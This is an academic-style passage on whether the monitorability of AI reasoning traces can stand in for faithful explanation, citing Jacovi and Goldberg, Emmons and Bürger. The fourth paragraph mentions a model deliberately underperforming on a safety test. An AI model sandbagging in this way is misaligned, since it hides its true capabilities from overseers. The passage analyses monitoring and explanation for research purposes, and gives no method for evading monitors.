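Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the property being monitored. A strong monitor can detect things in a trace that a weak one misses, and the same trace can show whether a program will work without showing why the model wrote it that way. A developer could therefore improve a model's monitorability score by using a better monitor, without changing the model. Monitorability thus seems unable to support a claim to have explained a decision, since the process behind the decision doesn't depend on who reads the trace.

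Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat-map, which shades punctuation whenever the output is wrong, illustrates the objection. It is highly monitorable for errors but does not explain how the system reached its output. A court or hospital that accepted a high monitorability score as evidence that a trace gave the real reasons for a decision would be making the mistake that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about in 2020.

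The usual reply is that someone deciding whether to let a model run a command needs a reliable warning before it runs, and that the warning is useful even if it doesn't explain the model's choice. Emmons and colleagues add the practical point that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, whereas researchers can count how many bad actions a monitor catches. Because a trace is in ordinary language, someone reading it may also notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

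This reply works for questions about outcomes, but less well for questions about influence. When a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and Bürger and colleagues point out that the concern is why it gave them. A monitor has to distinguish deliberate failure from inability, which requires at least part of a true explanation, but it can ignore almost everything else about how the model reached its answers.

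The reply also doesn't help people who are entitled to reasons. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications might be satisfied with a monitor that catches most improper refusals. But a refused applicant wants to know what counted against them, and they can't learn that from the monitor's success rate over thousands of other applications.
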